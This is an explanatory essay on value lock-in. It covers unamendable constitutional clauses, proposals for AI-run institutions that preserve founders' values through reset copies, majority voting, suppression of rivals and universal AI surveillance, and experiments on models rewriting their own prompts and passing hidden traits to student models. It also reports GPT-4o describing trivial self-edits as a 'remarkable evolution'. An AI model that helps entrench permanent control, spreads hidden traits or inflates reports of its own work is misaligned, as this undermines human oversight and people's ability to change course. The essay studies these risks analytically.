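Closed-minded people keep their values because they don't want to change them. Values might also last because nobody is able to change them, because nobody is permitted to, or because nobody remembers any alternative. Each of these can fail in a different way, so it matters which one a founding generation relies on.

### Able, willing, permitted, aware

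Some computer programs are nearly impossible to change. Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, runs on programs stored on a public network. According to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), more than a thousand volunteers took part in a ceremony that permanently ended anyone's ability to update, remove or control some of these programs. They kept running after the US Treasury imposed sanctions, and the North Korean users it was targeting could still withdraw their money. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because such programs are not property under the sanctions law, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. But the programs still depend on the network, and the people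 who operate it could agree to change its rules or switch it off.

MacAskill's Forethought essay gives an example of values that nobody wants to change. A religious believer uses some future technology to become permanently certain of their faith. The believer might also adopt a preference that protects itself, such as wanting to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to. The believer then has no reason to reverse the change, even if the technology to do so is readily available.

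In Germany, nobody is permitted to amend the constitution's principle of human dignity, however large the majority in favour.

The journalist Louisa Lim has some evidence of forgetting from China. She showed the famous 1989 photograph of a man standing in front of a tank to 100 students at four Beijing universities that had been prominent in that year's protests. Only 15 recognised it, she says in PBS's *Tiananmen Square resonates in China despite enforced amnesia*. One said that it looked like Tiananmen but couldn't be. Fear could account for part of the result, since some of the others may have recognised the photograph but thought it safer not to say.

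An inability to change values ends when somebody invents a way to do it, a ban ends when people stop enforcing it, and forgotten ideas can be rediscovered in an old book or thought of again. A regime that combined all four obstacles would be much harder to change than one that relied on a single obstacle. If each obstacle failed independently in one century out of ten, all four would fail together in only one century out of 10,000. But the failures probably wouldn't be independent, since the fall of a government can end its censorship and its policing at once.

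### Clauses that nobody may amend

Germany's parliament can usually amend the constitution, the Basic Law, with two-thirds of the members of the lower house and two-thirds of the votes in the upper house. But Article 79(3) makes some amendments "inadmissible" however large the majority, according to the English text in Constitute Project's *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)* (1949). Parliament may not change the division of the country into federal states, the states' basic role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters were reacting to the failure of the Weimar Republic.

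Lawyers call these provisions eternity clauses. According to Garlicki and Roznai's *Introduction* (2019), the scholar Michael Hein has traced them to the American Revolution and found that most European constitutions now contain one. Courts in several countries have enforced them. In 2019, Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck down an amendment about security clearance for judges even though the Slovak constitution has no explicit eternity clause.

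Politicians have also found ways around unamendable constitutional clauses. Portugal amended its own. Hungary adopted an entirely new constitution, and the legal scholar Gábor Halmai, whom Garlicki and Roznai quote, argues that no unamendable clause could have prevented it. Turkey's Constitutional Court used to strike down amendments, but became much more reluctant to do so as the governing party gained almost total control of the judiciary.

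El Salvador is a recent case. Its 1886 constitution banned consecutive presidential terms and declared the ban unamendable, but the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez got round it in 1939 with a new constitution that made an exception for him. The 1983 constitution also declared its rules on presidential alternation unamendable, and required two successive legislatures to approve any other amendment. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, describes how this protection failed:

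1. In May 2021 the legislature removed every judge of the constitutional court and appointed new ones the same day. Four months later they allowed President Nayib Bukele to run for a second consecutive term.
2. In April 2024 the outgoing legislature approved a change that let a single legislature amend the constitution, and the next legislature ratified it in January 2025. The new text kept the ban on changing the rules about presidential alternation.
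3. On 31 July 2025 the legislature changed those rules anyway, by 57 votes to 3. Approving and ratifying the changes, which allow indefinite re-election, took three hours and 47 minutes.

The legislators never lifted the ban on amending these rules. Olmedo has a good case that their vote was invalid, but no independent court remained to say so.

### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

Article 79(3) doesn't list Article 79 among the things it protects. Read literally, it lets parliament use its two-thirds majorities to delete Article 79(3) and then amend whatever it had protected. Whether this makes sense is an old puzzle about laws that govern their own change.

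Suppose a constitution says an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states approve it. The states use this rule to adopt a stricter one that requires all of them to approve. The Danish logician and jurist Alf Ross treated the change as a deduction. The old rule is one premise, the fact that three-quarters of the states approved the new rule is another, and the conclusion is that the new rule is valid. But under the new rule, approval by three-quarters is not enough, so the conclusion contradicts the first premise, which can't happen in a sound argument.

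Ross rejected the natural reply that the old rule stops applying the moment the new one starts, because the deduction would then lose a premise halfway through. He proposed instead that the new rule gets its authority from an unwritten, higher rule that permits such changes. No rule is above that higher one, so nobody could ever change it.

The philosopher Peter Suber thinks law can avoid both the contradiction and the unchangeable rule, even if the contradiction is a real problem for logic. He points out in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990) that 47 of the 50 American states have used an amendment rule to amend itself, and that lawyers find this largely uncontroversial. In his view, a rule is law because citizens and officials accept it as law, and they can accept a rule with a contradictory origin. This also means no legal rule is permanent. If a later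 generation and its officials decide that nobody can bind their successors forever, they can repeal an "immutable" clause, and courts usually let them.

This account of how law works fits El Salvador well. A prohibition always depends on people who want to enforce it. German judges have wanted to for more than 75 years, but each new judge could change that. A founding generation could avoid this risk if it could appoint enforcers who never retired and never changed their minds.

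### Founders who can be woken up

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how to build such enforcers in their Forethought report. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They also assume that its makers can give it the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They expect this to be easier than the general problem of aligning AI, because the enforcers need only human-level ability and a dominant power could ban competing systems. Their method has five parts:

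1. Store the values in whole minds. Written instructions leave out too much, and nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think of a new technology. Founders could instead leave copies of their own minds, if brain emulation becomes possible, or AI systems that had discussed a huge range of borderline cases with them.

2. Copy these minds without loss. Digital files don't degrade with copying if computers check for errors and correct them. Copies in many places would survive any local disaster.

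3. Consult reset copies. When a hard question arises, the institution starts up a stored mind in its original state, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

4. Take majority votes. Several copies hear the evidence in different orders and judge separately, so that one mind's random lapse does not decide the matter. Similar checks apply to the AI systems that do everyday work. For example, copies that had spent much less time on a research topic would have to approve each of a researcher's new ideas.

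5. Suppress rivals. The institution stops anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its economic or military strength, or leaving to settle space beyond its control.

If necessary, the institution could assign an AI system to each person to watch them at all times. In 2022, renting eight computer chips that together had roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion would cost $700 trillion, around seven times the world's annual output. A hundredfold fall in the price would reduce this to about 7% of output. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to get much cheaper and the world much richer, and they doubt that so much surveillance would be needed.

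### How many copies are enough?

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in each period, and the errors are independent. At the end of each period the copies vote, and the institution resets any that disagree with the majority. The founders' values are lost if more than half of the copies go wrong in the same period.

With three copies, this happens if exactly two go wrong or all three do:

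3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

That is about 0.03% per period, and the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 periods is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%.

| Copies | Chance of failure in one period | Chance of failure within 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

Every two extra copies cut the risk to about a thirtieth. Over a million periods, even five copies would almost certainly fail, but nine would have only about a 1% chance of failing. Permanence therefore requires few extra copies, as long as the errors are independent. For long computations, Finnveden and colleagues cite work going back to John von Neumann in the 1950s showing that the extra hardware needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

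The repairs matter as much as the copies do. If nobody resets the faulty copies, each one has a 37% chance of still being sound after 100 periods. The chance that at least two out of three are sound is only 30%, so by then three unrepaired copies are less reliable than one.

### Errors that every copy shares

If each period also carries a 0.1% chance of an error that affects all the copies at once, such as a hidden design flaw or a faulty update, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 periods is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. That chance is the same for five copies as for five million, because a vote can't correct a mistake that every copy has made.

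Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that small hardware faults occur independently, but not larger disruptions, such as a meteor hitting a data centre. Storing copies in different places protects against a meteor strike, but neither it nor error correction prevents errors that come from thinking. Error correction ensures only that a computer runs its program correctly, and a mind that runs perfectly can still change its values after hearing an argument.

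Voting among copies can make the founders' values more likely to change. Suppose an argument against those values has a 60% chance of persuading each copy, independently of the others. A majority of five copies would then be persuaded 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies 98% of the time. Voting removes random mistakes, but it also makes a change almost certain when each copy is more likely than not to accept it.

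Giving the copies their information in different orders would help if the argument worked only in one order. The institution could also use minds of several designs, which would be less likely to share a weakness. But it would then be harder to ensure that they all started with exactly the same values.

### What the founders never thought of

Suppose the founders lock in the rule that each adult gets one vote, and 500 years later a woman makes a thousand digital copies of herself. The copies claim a thousand votes because they are adults, while their neighbours say she is still one person. The institution can wake a founder and ask, but the founder never had an opinion on this. If the founder's answer depends on which side speaks first, the stored values didn't determine it.

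Finnveden and colleagues count this kind of dependence on order as one sign that a mind's values have drifted. Another is an obvious contradiction between what it now wants and what the original clearly stated. A third is that a less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of the newer version's views, feels sure that they break a rule it never wanted broken. This last sign can also appear when the newer version has learned something but its values haven't drifted. A founder who believed that fish feel nothing might call a later version's concern for fish a betrayal, even if that version had only learned that fish can feel.

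An institution that worried more about its values drifting than about their being wrong could refuse to think about such questions. It could choose a tolerable option, then build simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep everyone away from it. It could also stop all philosophy, and if necessary all new technology, so that unfamiliar situations would rarely arise. Finnveden and colleagues note that even incoherent values might last if nobody is allowed to examine them. They list this kind of stagnation among an institution's options, but hope few would choose it.

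A society that stopped developing technology too early could not leave Earth before the sun makes it uninhabitable for complex life, in one to two billion years. This is partly why their confidence depends on the timescale. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. They think stability for trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

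Some founders would want later generations to learn, so their institution could block bribery, propaganda and copying errors but let values change through reflection or democratic votes. It would need many of the same safeguards as an institution designed to fix values permanently. If long reflection led every society that allowed it to similar conclusions, only societies that refused to reflect could keep very different values indefinitely.

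### Why rulers have failed to stop change so far

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies as they were. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* lists reasons why they couldn't. They died, and new generations replaced the old. They could not see or control most of what happened in their territory, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Elected governments have mostly wanted to improve their societies rather than freeze them. Karnofsky thinks technology could weaken all of these sources of change, including the desire to improve, because a government may prefer to protect what it has once its society has made most of the improvements it can.

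Values could become harder to change if leaders no longer died. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. It is unclear how much difference an end to ageing alone would make. Finnveden and colleagues mention Bryan Caplan's argument that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also mention Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

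An immortal ruler's values can also change. Lersch found in panel surveys that attitudes shift by about 0.07 standard deviations a decade. At that rate, over 1,000 years, attitudes would move by about 7 standard deviations if they kept shifting in one direction, and typically by about 0.7 if they changed direction at random every decade.

Self-modification could stop even this. MacAskill worries that ordinary people, not just fanatics, might use it, because they could face social pressure to make their hatred of some condemned opinion permanent. But a fixed belief doesn't settle everything that follows from it. For example, two people who can't doubt the same scripture can still disagree about what it requires.

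A ruler who could design people to be loyal would not need to watch them. MacAskill expects the citizens of a future dictatorship to support it sincerely because they will have been designed to. Finnveden and colleagues put more weight on surveillance, which works even on people who hate the regime but has to continue for as long as they hate it. Designing people could also fix values without a dictator, if most parents and companies gave the beings they created the moral views of the day. But many designers would not all choose the same views, so this might preserve a variety of values.

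New inventions have often changed values too. Farming let people live together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. MacAskill thinks this source of change would end at *technological maturity*, when a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can. Nobody knows how far off that is, or how a civilisation could tell that nothing important was left to find. But an already dominant power might be able to fix its values sooner, because a new invention would rarely let a weak opponent overthrow it.

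### Rivals, borders and aliens

Outsiders are a harder source of change to remove. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Rivals can also cause change without threatening anyone. Caplan argues that communist officials lost faith in the Soviet system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier.

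Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to end, but he gives three ways competition might end. The first country to automate research could quickly get the equivalent of centuries ahead, the great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. If competition continued, he thinks the long-run result could still be fairly predictable, with the most ambitious and aggressive beings taking over.

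MacAskill calls the third possibility *defence-dominance*. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers learned to overcome them, but he thinks that star systems might be defensible forever. Whoever claimed them first could then keep them, so a rule like "finders keepers" might determine who held most of the galaxy's resources for the rest of time. Secure borders don't fix values by themselves, though, because the inhabitants of a safe star system could still change their religion repeatedly.

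Aliens with stronger weapons than ours might arrive and end a lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which we will not see another civilisation for billions of years, so this risk matters little for a lock-in that lasts a few million years. If a single institution still controlled our group of galaxies in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space would by then prevent nearly all outsiders from ever reaching it.

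### Lock-in escape velocity

No government today could secure its power for a million years, but MacAskill thinks it might not have to do so all at once. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They could use those years to secure the next 20, then those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Finnveden and colleagues add that a gradual process requires fewer resources at any one time and leaves time to develop missing technology and decide which values to keep.

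If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, seventeen periods add up to about 1.3 million years. Leaders with a 95% chance of getting through each period have a 42% chance of getting through all seventeen. If they instead faced the same 5% risk every ten years, they would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

To last indefinitely, they would also need the risk of losing power to shrink over time. If the risk is 5% in the first period and halves in each later one, their chance of never losing power is about 90%.

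Holding power for 20 years does not obviously let a government secure the next 40. The Soviet leadership had about seven decades to entrench itself and still lost power. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on AI making entrenchment much easier than it was for Soviet leaders. He also suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its AI-run institutions on liberal ideas from its constitution, the country's founders may already have begun such a process.

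The same process could keep the future open. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines that the leading country pauses AI development for a month to think, decides it needs longer, and extends the pause. He also imagines a month-long global convention that adopts a constitution for one year while it continues to negotiate. Jacob Watts objects in a comment that rulers who want power have a constant motive to extend it, while people who are reflecting may change their motives along the way. He adds that a convention that fixes the rules for a month, and then for a year, could itself be sliding into lock-in.

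### Would anyone do it?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible but say little about how likely it is. For their mechanism to fix the world's values, somebody has to learn to build AI with reliable goals, one power or a lasting coalition has to become dominant, that power or coalition has to want permanent values, and its plan has to work. This outcome could be unlikely even if each step is likely. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 24%.

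The third condition may be the weakest. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never change. A ruler could instead keep the power to change the goals and design the system to resist everyone else. How much values could still change would then depend on the ruler's character. MacAskill grants that a dictator might later give up power or reflect at length, but he doesn't expect it, because dictators tend to want to keep power and never have to listen to opposing arguments.

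People without grand ambitions might also take steps towards lock-in. If AI speeds up invention and war, leaders may want much stronger institutions just to stay alive and in office for a normal lifetime, and once those exist, extending them could take little extra effort. Groups that disagree about most things might still want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues also think values might stabilise without much deliberate effort if people stopped dying, nothing was left to invent, and AI systems were easy to align and equally effective whatever their goals.

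MacAskill estimates that the overall effect will be to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third this century. He gives no calculation, so the figure is best read as a summary of his judgement. The reduction is also smaller than it may sound, because when the variance falls by a third, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, falls by only 18%.

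The first draw from the Pólya urn has exactly this effect, cutting the variance of the final share of red balls from 1/12 to 1/18. If that draw is red, blue still has a one in four chance of ending in the majority.

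## Experiments in which language models rewrite themselves or train other models

Researchers can't rerun human history, but they can start the same language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, from the same point many times and examine every version that follows. This lets them test whether the models end up with the same values each time. Developers also write down the values they want a model to have. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements guide training. A lineage of models can therefore begin with something like a founding document, and its generations last months or minutes instead of decades.

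### How far models build their successors

Models already do much of the work of building the next ones. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the Claude model was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the possible improvement, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

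Anthropic says that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at pursuing them and can't yet design its own successor. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the company says that if Claude learned to do so, each version could build the next without human involvement.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had been "instrumental in creating itself". *The Recursive Loop*, an online book chapter, says this meant the model helped debug its own training and diagnose failures in its tests.

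In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors.

These accounts come from companies describing their own products, and they measure code and speed, which are weak evidence about values. At Anthropic, people still set the goals. A lineage in which each AI system chooses the next one's values exists only in experiments.

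### Six models that rewrote their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to rewrite their own *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and wrote an evaluation. It could then adopt the draft as the next version and leave a note for its successor, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help. Most other runs ended at a limit of 20 versions.

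In each run, the model received one of three instructions: it could do whatever it liked with the tools, with no set goal; it should make a happier version of itself; or it should make a better version, with "better" left for it to define. Each model did three runs per instruction, for a total of 54, and the models declared themselves finished in 31 of them.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total |
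|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
| All | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depended more on the model than on the instruction. The share of runs that stopped did vary more across models (11% to 100%) than across instructions (39% to 83%), but much of the difference between models comes from the two Claude models, which stopped every time. The other four models stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 when trying to be happier and 1 of 12 when trying to be better, which is a wider spread than the one between those four models. For Grok-4 and GPT-5.1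 in particular, stopping depended mostly on the instruction.

Claude Opus also discarded 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o discarded 4%. The Claude models held 14 to 18 test conversations for each version, and the two OpenAI models held fewer than three. To stop, a model has to conclude that a possible change isn't worth making, and GPT-4o hardly ever did. When Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the limit, it reached 101 versions without stopping. Testing alone doesn't explain which models stopped, though, because Grok-4 repeated old test questions on new versions more often than any other model and still never stopped when told to make itself better.

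Many of the later changes were trivial. At version 50, GPT-4o kept the eight sections of version 49 and swapped adjectives and labels, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". In its note, it described a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward".

### Did the new versions behave differently?

Stroganov checked 76 comparisons from the runs that aimed for a better version. In each, the model answered one of its own test questions under the older prompt and again under the newer one. Using the older prompt, it then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. The verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

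GPT-4o's 20 comparisons, which ran from its first change to version 96, produced no consistent preference. GPT-5.1's newer version won 3 of 18 comparisons and lost 8, mostly because its prompts had grown long and its answers wordy. Claude Opus had the best result, 7 wins out of 10, but most of these wins came from comparing its first prompt with no prompt. In six comparisons of later changes by the two Claude models, the newer version won two and lost two, and the other two had no clear verdict.

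About 30% of the distinct words in each version GPT-4o wrote were new. This change in wording resembles value drift, but the test found no sign that the model's behaviour drifted too. None of the models accounted for the possibility that a single test conversation might be misleading by chance, so they could not reliably tell an improvement from noise. Designers who rely on their own judgement to approve a successor face the same problem.

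Gemini-3 Pro came closest to a cycle. In one run aimed at happiness, it gave itself a series of personas, each rejecting the one before. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, then replaced the Gardener with the Resonator on the grounds that managing a garden is a burden. Versions 10, 14 and 19 were Weavers, and versions 5, 11, 15 and 20 were gardeners of some kind. The strict and lax families in the earlier example also alternate because each generation rejects the one before. But Gemini's order varied and the run lasted only 20 versions, so we can't tell whether the cycle would have continued.

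The Claude runs settled, usually within three versions. Their final prompts look like fixed points because the models left them unchanged, but the evidence is thin, since each run ended when the model declared its prompt finished and nobody knows whether it would have resumed editing if asked again. The final prompts also differed, and those from Claude Sonnet's three happiness runs ranged from 8 to 203 words. None of these end points is an absorbing state, because anyone with access could have replaced the prompt.

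### What happened to the values

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in the final prompts of at least five of each model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too, except with GPT-4o, where it appeared in four. Stroganov also searched for words about domination, deception or seeking power in the 134 prompts that models wrote without an assigned goal, and found none.

Yet 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four core families of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) between one version and the next. Some of these losses came from shortening the prompt. In one run, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." That version has no words for helpfulness or uncertainty, though the model may have been just as helpful. GPT-4o and Gemini replaced some value words with others at a fairly steady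 rate.

If these losses had been random and permanent, a run of 101 versions should have lost most of its original values. GPT-4o's long run kept the shared core of value words to the end, so something must have kept restoring the words that were lost.

The likely source is the model's *weights*, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds. They stayed the same throughout and produced every new prompt. To test this, Stroganov asked the unmodified models three neutral questions about their values and compared the answers with the final prompts, using 14 families of value words. For each of the five models still available, the final prompts overlapped more with that model's original answers than with the other models'. The differences were small, ranging from 0.03 for Grok-4 to 0.17 for GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because the original answers usually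 mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 families, which made all the models look alike.

This roughly matches the earlier equation with an anchor. The prompt could drift, but the weights kept pulling it back, much as a shared prior does in iterated learning. If the weights are the anchor, a model that rewrites only its prompt has little influence over the values of later generations, while the developer who trained the weights has a lot. A model that could retrain its successor's weights would change the anchor itself, but none of these runs allowed that.

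The runs also do not test path dependence, because they all started from an empty prompt. Testing whether a founder's values last would require starting some runs with a prompt that praises obedience and others with one that praises independence, then checking whether they end with the same values.

Other limits make the results tentative. With three runs for each combination, one different outcome changes a rate by 33 percentage points. The study measures the values stated in the prompts, but a model can keep the word "honest" in its prompt while misleading people. The companies may also have added instructions that Stroganov couldn't see. Claude models classified the prompts in several analyses and helped write the paper, which Stroganov discloses as a possible source of bias. The six models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.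 Google withdrew the Gemini model before Stroganov could include it in the behaviour test.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and this does change the weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a preference can pass from one model to another through text that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

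1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They delete any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, 10,000 of them in this case, without ever showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the cat.

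One hypothesis is that a model's weights contain accidental links, so that making certain numbers more likely also makes the word "cat" more likely. A student with the same weights as the teacher would have the same links, so learning the teacher's numbers would also strengthen the preference for cats. That would explain why Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely requires teacher and student to share a *base model*, the trained network from which developers derive more specialised versions.

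Experiments in 2026 mostly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, in both directions, and found no transfer. But in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model was trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model. It then named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named it in 57% to 80%. The same paper cites work in which traits crossed between model families through ordinary prose, so the condition may apply mainly to numbers.

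Skills can also pass from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated questions. After training on those answers, a student from the same base model improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, from about 27%, while a student from a different base model didn't improve. Another training set-up raised the gain to 32.5 points.

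In the first set-up, the student closed about a quarter of the gap between the base model and its teacher. Suppose that student then taught another copy of the base model, which closed a quarter of the gap between the base model and its own teacher, and so on. After three steps, less than 2% of the first teacher's advantage would be left. This lineage would settle at the base model's level, just as the halfway rule settles at 6, but it would get there faster. The experiment measured only one step, so a longer chain might behave differently.

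Copying is also inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes pick up a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical. Over many generations, such errors could cause drift, and related preferences might replace one another without anyone choosing the change.

The effect may be too fragile to matter for long. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a correction to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also varied with the correction's *rank*, which sets how complex the correction can be. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 50% at rank 32, but in only 1% at rank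 2 and 22% at rank 256. When the researchers tested the rank-32 model without the system prompt used during its training, the figure fell to 13%.

A model trained on another model's output can pick up its traits, but changing a prompt can prevent this, so founders could hardly rely on it to control later models. It matters more as a source of accidents, because a company that derives many models from one base and trains some of them on the others' output could pass on traits that nobody noticed, even if it checked the text. A new base model would probably interrupt the process.

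### When a model learns from the people it advises

Models also learn from people, who may themselves have learned from models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "lock-in" to mean that some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. This is looser than the definition of value lock-in used so far, although the paper's mathematical model requires the beliefs to be irreversible.

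In the model, people estimate an unknown quantity. At each step they make a new measurement, with some random error, and consult an AI system that has learned from everyone's estimates. They treat its answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates. They therefore count some of their evidence twice and become overconfident, and the AI system then learns from their overconfidence.

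Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the system gives each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight that people give the system's. A weight of 1 means that they trust the other source as much as their own. Evidence that goes from people to the system and back returns multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

Everyone's estimate approaches the truth if this product is 1 or less, but almost certainly never does if it is more than 1. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so the influence of the earliest measurements quadruples on every round trip, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, too slowly to outweigh them. Everyone becomes confident in an answer that depends on early random errors. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the influence of those errors fades.

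Above the threshold, early accidents determine where the group settles, as in a Pólya urn. For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to pass it. But if the system simply averages their estimates, λ₁ is 1/100 and the product equals λ₂, so people would have to trust the system more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows. The result also assumes that people never work out where the system's confidence comes from, and anyone who did could escape by lowering λ₂.

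They next simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and used the same model as an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. The four topics came from real Reddit debates, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. Opinions converged on all four, usually near one end of the scale. In a debate about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

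Simple averaging would have left that group near 0.5, so something else moved it. The model's own bias may have, since the same model played every part and a chain of identical learners tends to end at their shared prior. The simulated people also had instructions about how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside. The simulation therefore shows that a group can settle in this way, but it doesn't show that real people would stay there.

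Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured their diversity by how widely they were spread across a tree of related ideas. Over the year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users, but the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one.

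Slow changes in who used the service can't easily explain a sudden turn at those dates. But the evidence weakened when the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences. All six of their measures pointed towards less diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started using the new versions for different tasks. Even if the updates did cause the drops, a year of narrower conversation doesn't show that anyone's values have become impossible to change.

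Giving everyone a different assistant might not prevent lock-in. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how people write with AI help and finds that one shared model can make their language much more alike, while personalised models can preserve the differences. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant that fits its user closely wins the user's trust and then holds them to the preferences it first learned. Together, these papers suggest that a society could keep its variety while each person in it becomes harder to change, like the families with full control whose mixture of values froze.

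The trap depends on the assistant staying the same, but so far assistants have changed quickly. Google alone launched four Gemini 4 models in the autumn of 2026. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says the long-run effects of the loop between people and models are unknown. It predicts that the risk of uniform advice will depend partly on how few companies supply the models and how closely people follow the advice.

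## Whether competition removes human-like minds

In those experiments, a model that rewrote its prompt badly lost nothing because it had no rivals. Outside the laboratory, people, companies and AI systems compete for money, computing power and customers, and lineages that gain more of these can usually make more descendants. Selection can then determine which values prevail, even though no generation chose the result.

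Imagine a future economy in which nearly all minds are human-like, but one in a thousand has dropped everything that doesn't help it work, such as music, jokes and holidays. If these stripped-down minds grow 2% faster per generation, then after n generations there are

(1/999) × 1.02ⁿ

of them for every human-like mind. The numbers are equal when 1.02ⁿ reaches 999, after about 349 generations. Another 232 generations bring the stripped-down minds to 99% of the population. An advantage of only 0.2% would have the same result but take about ten times as long.

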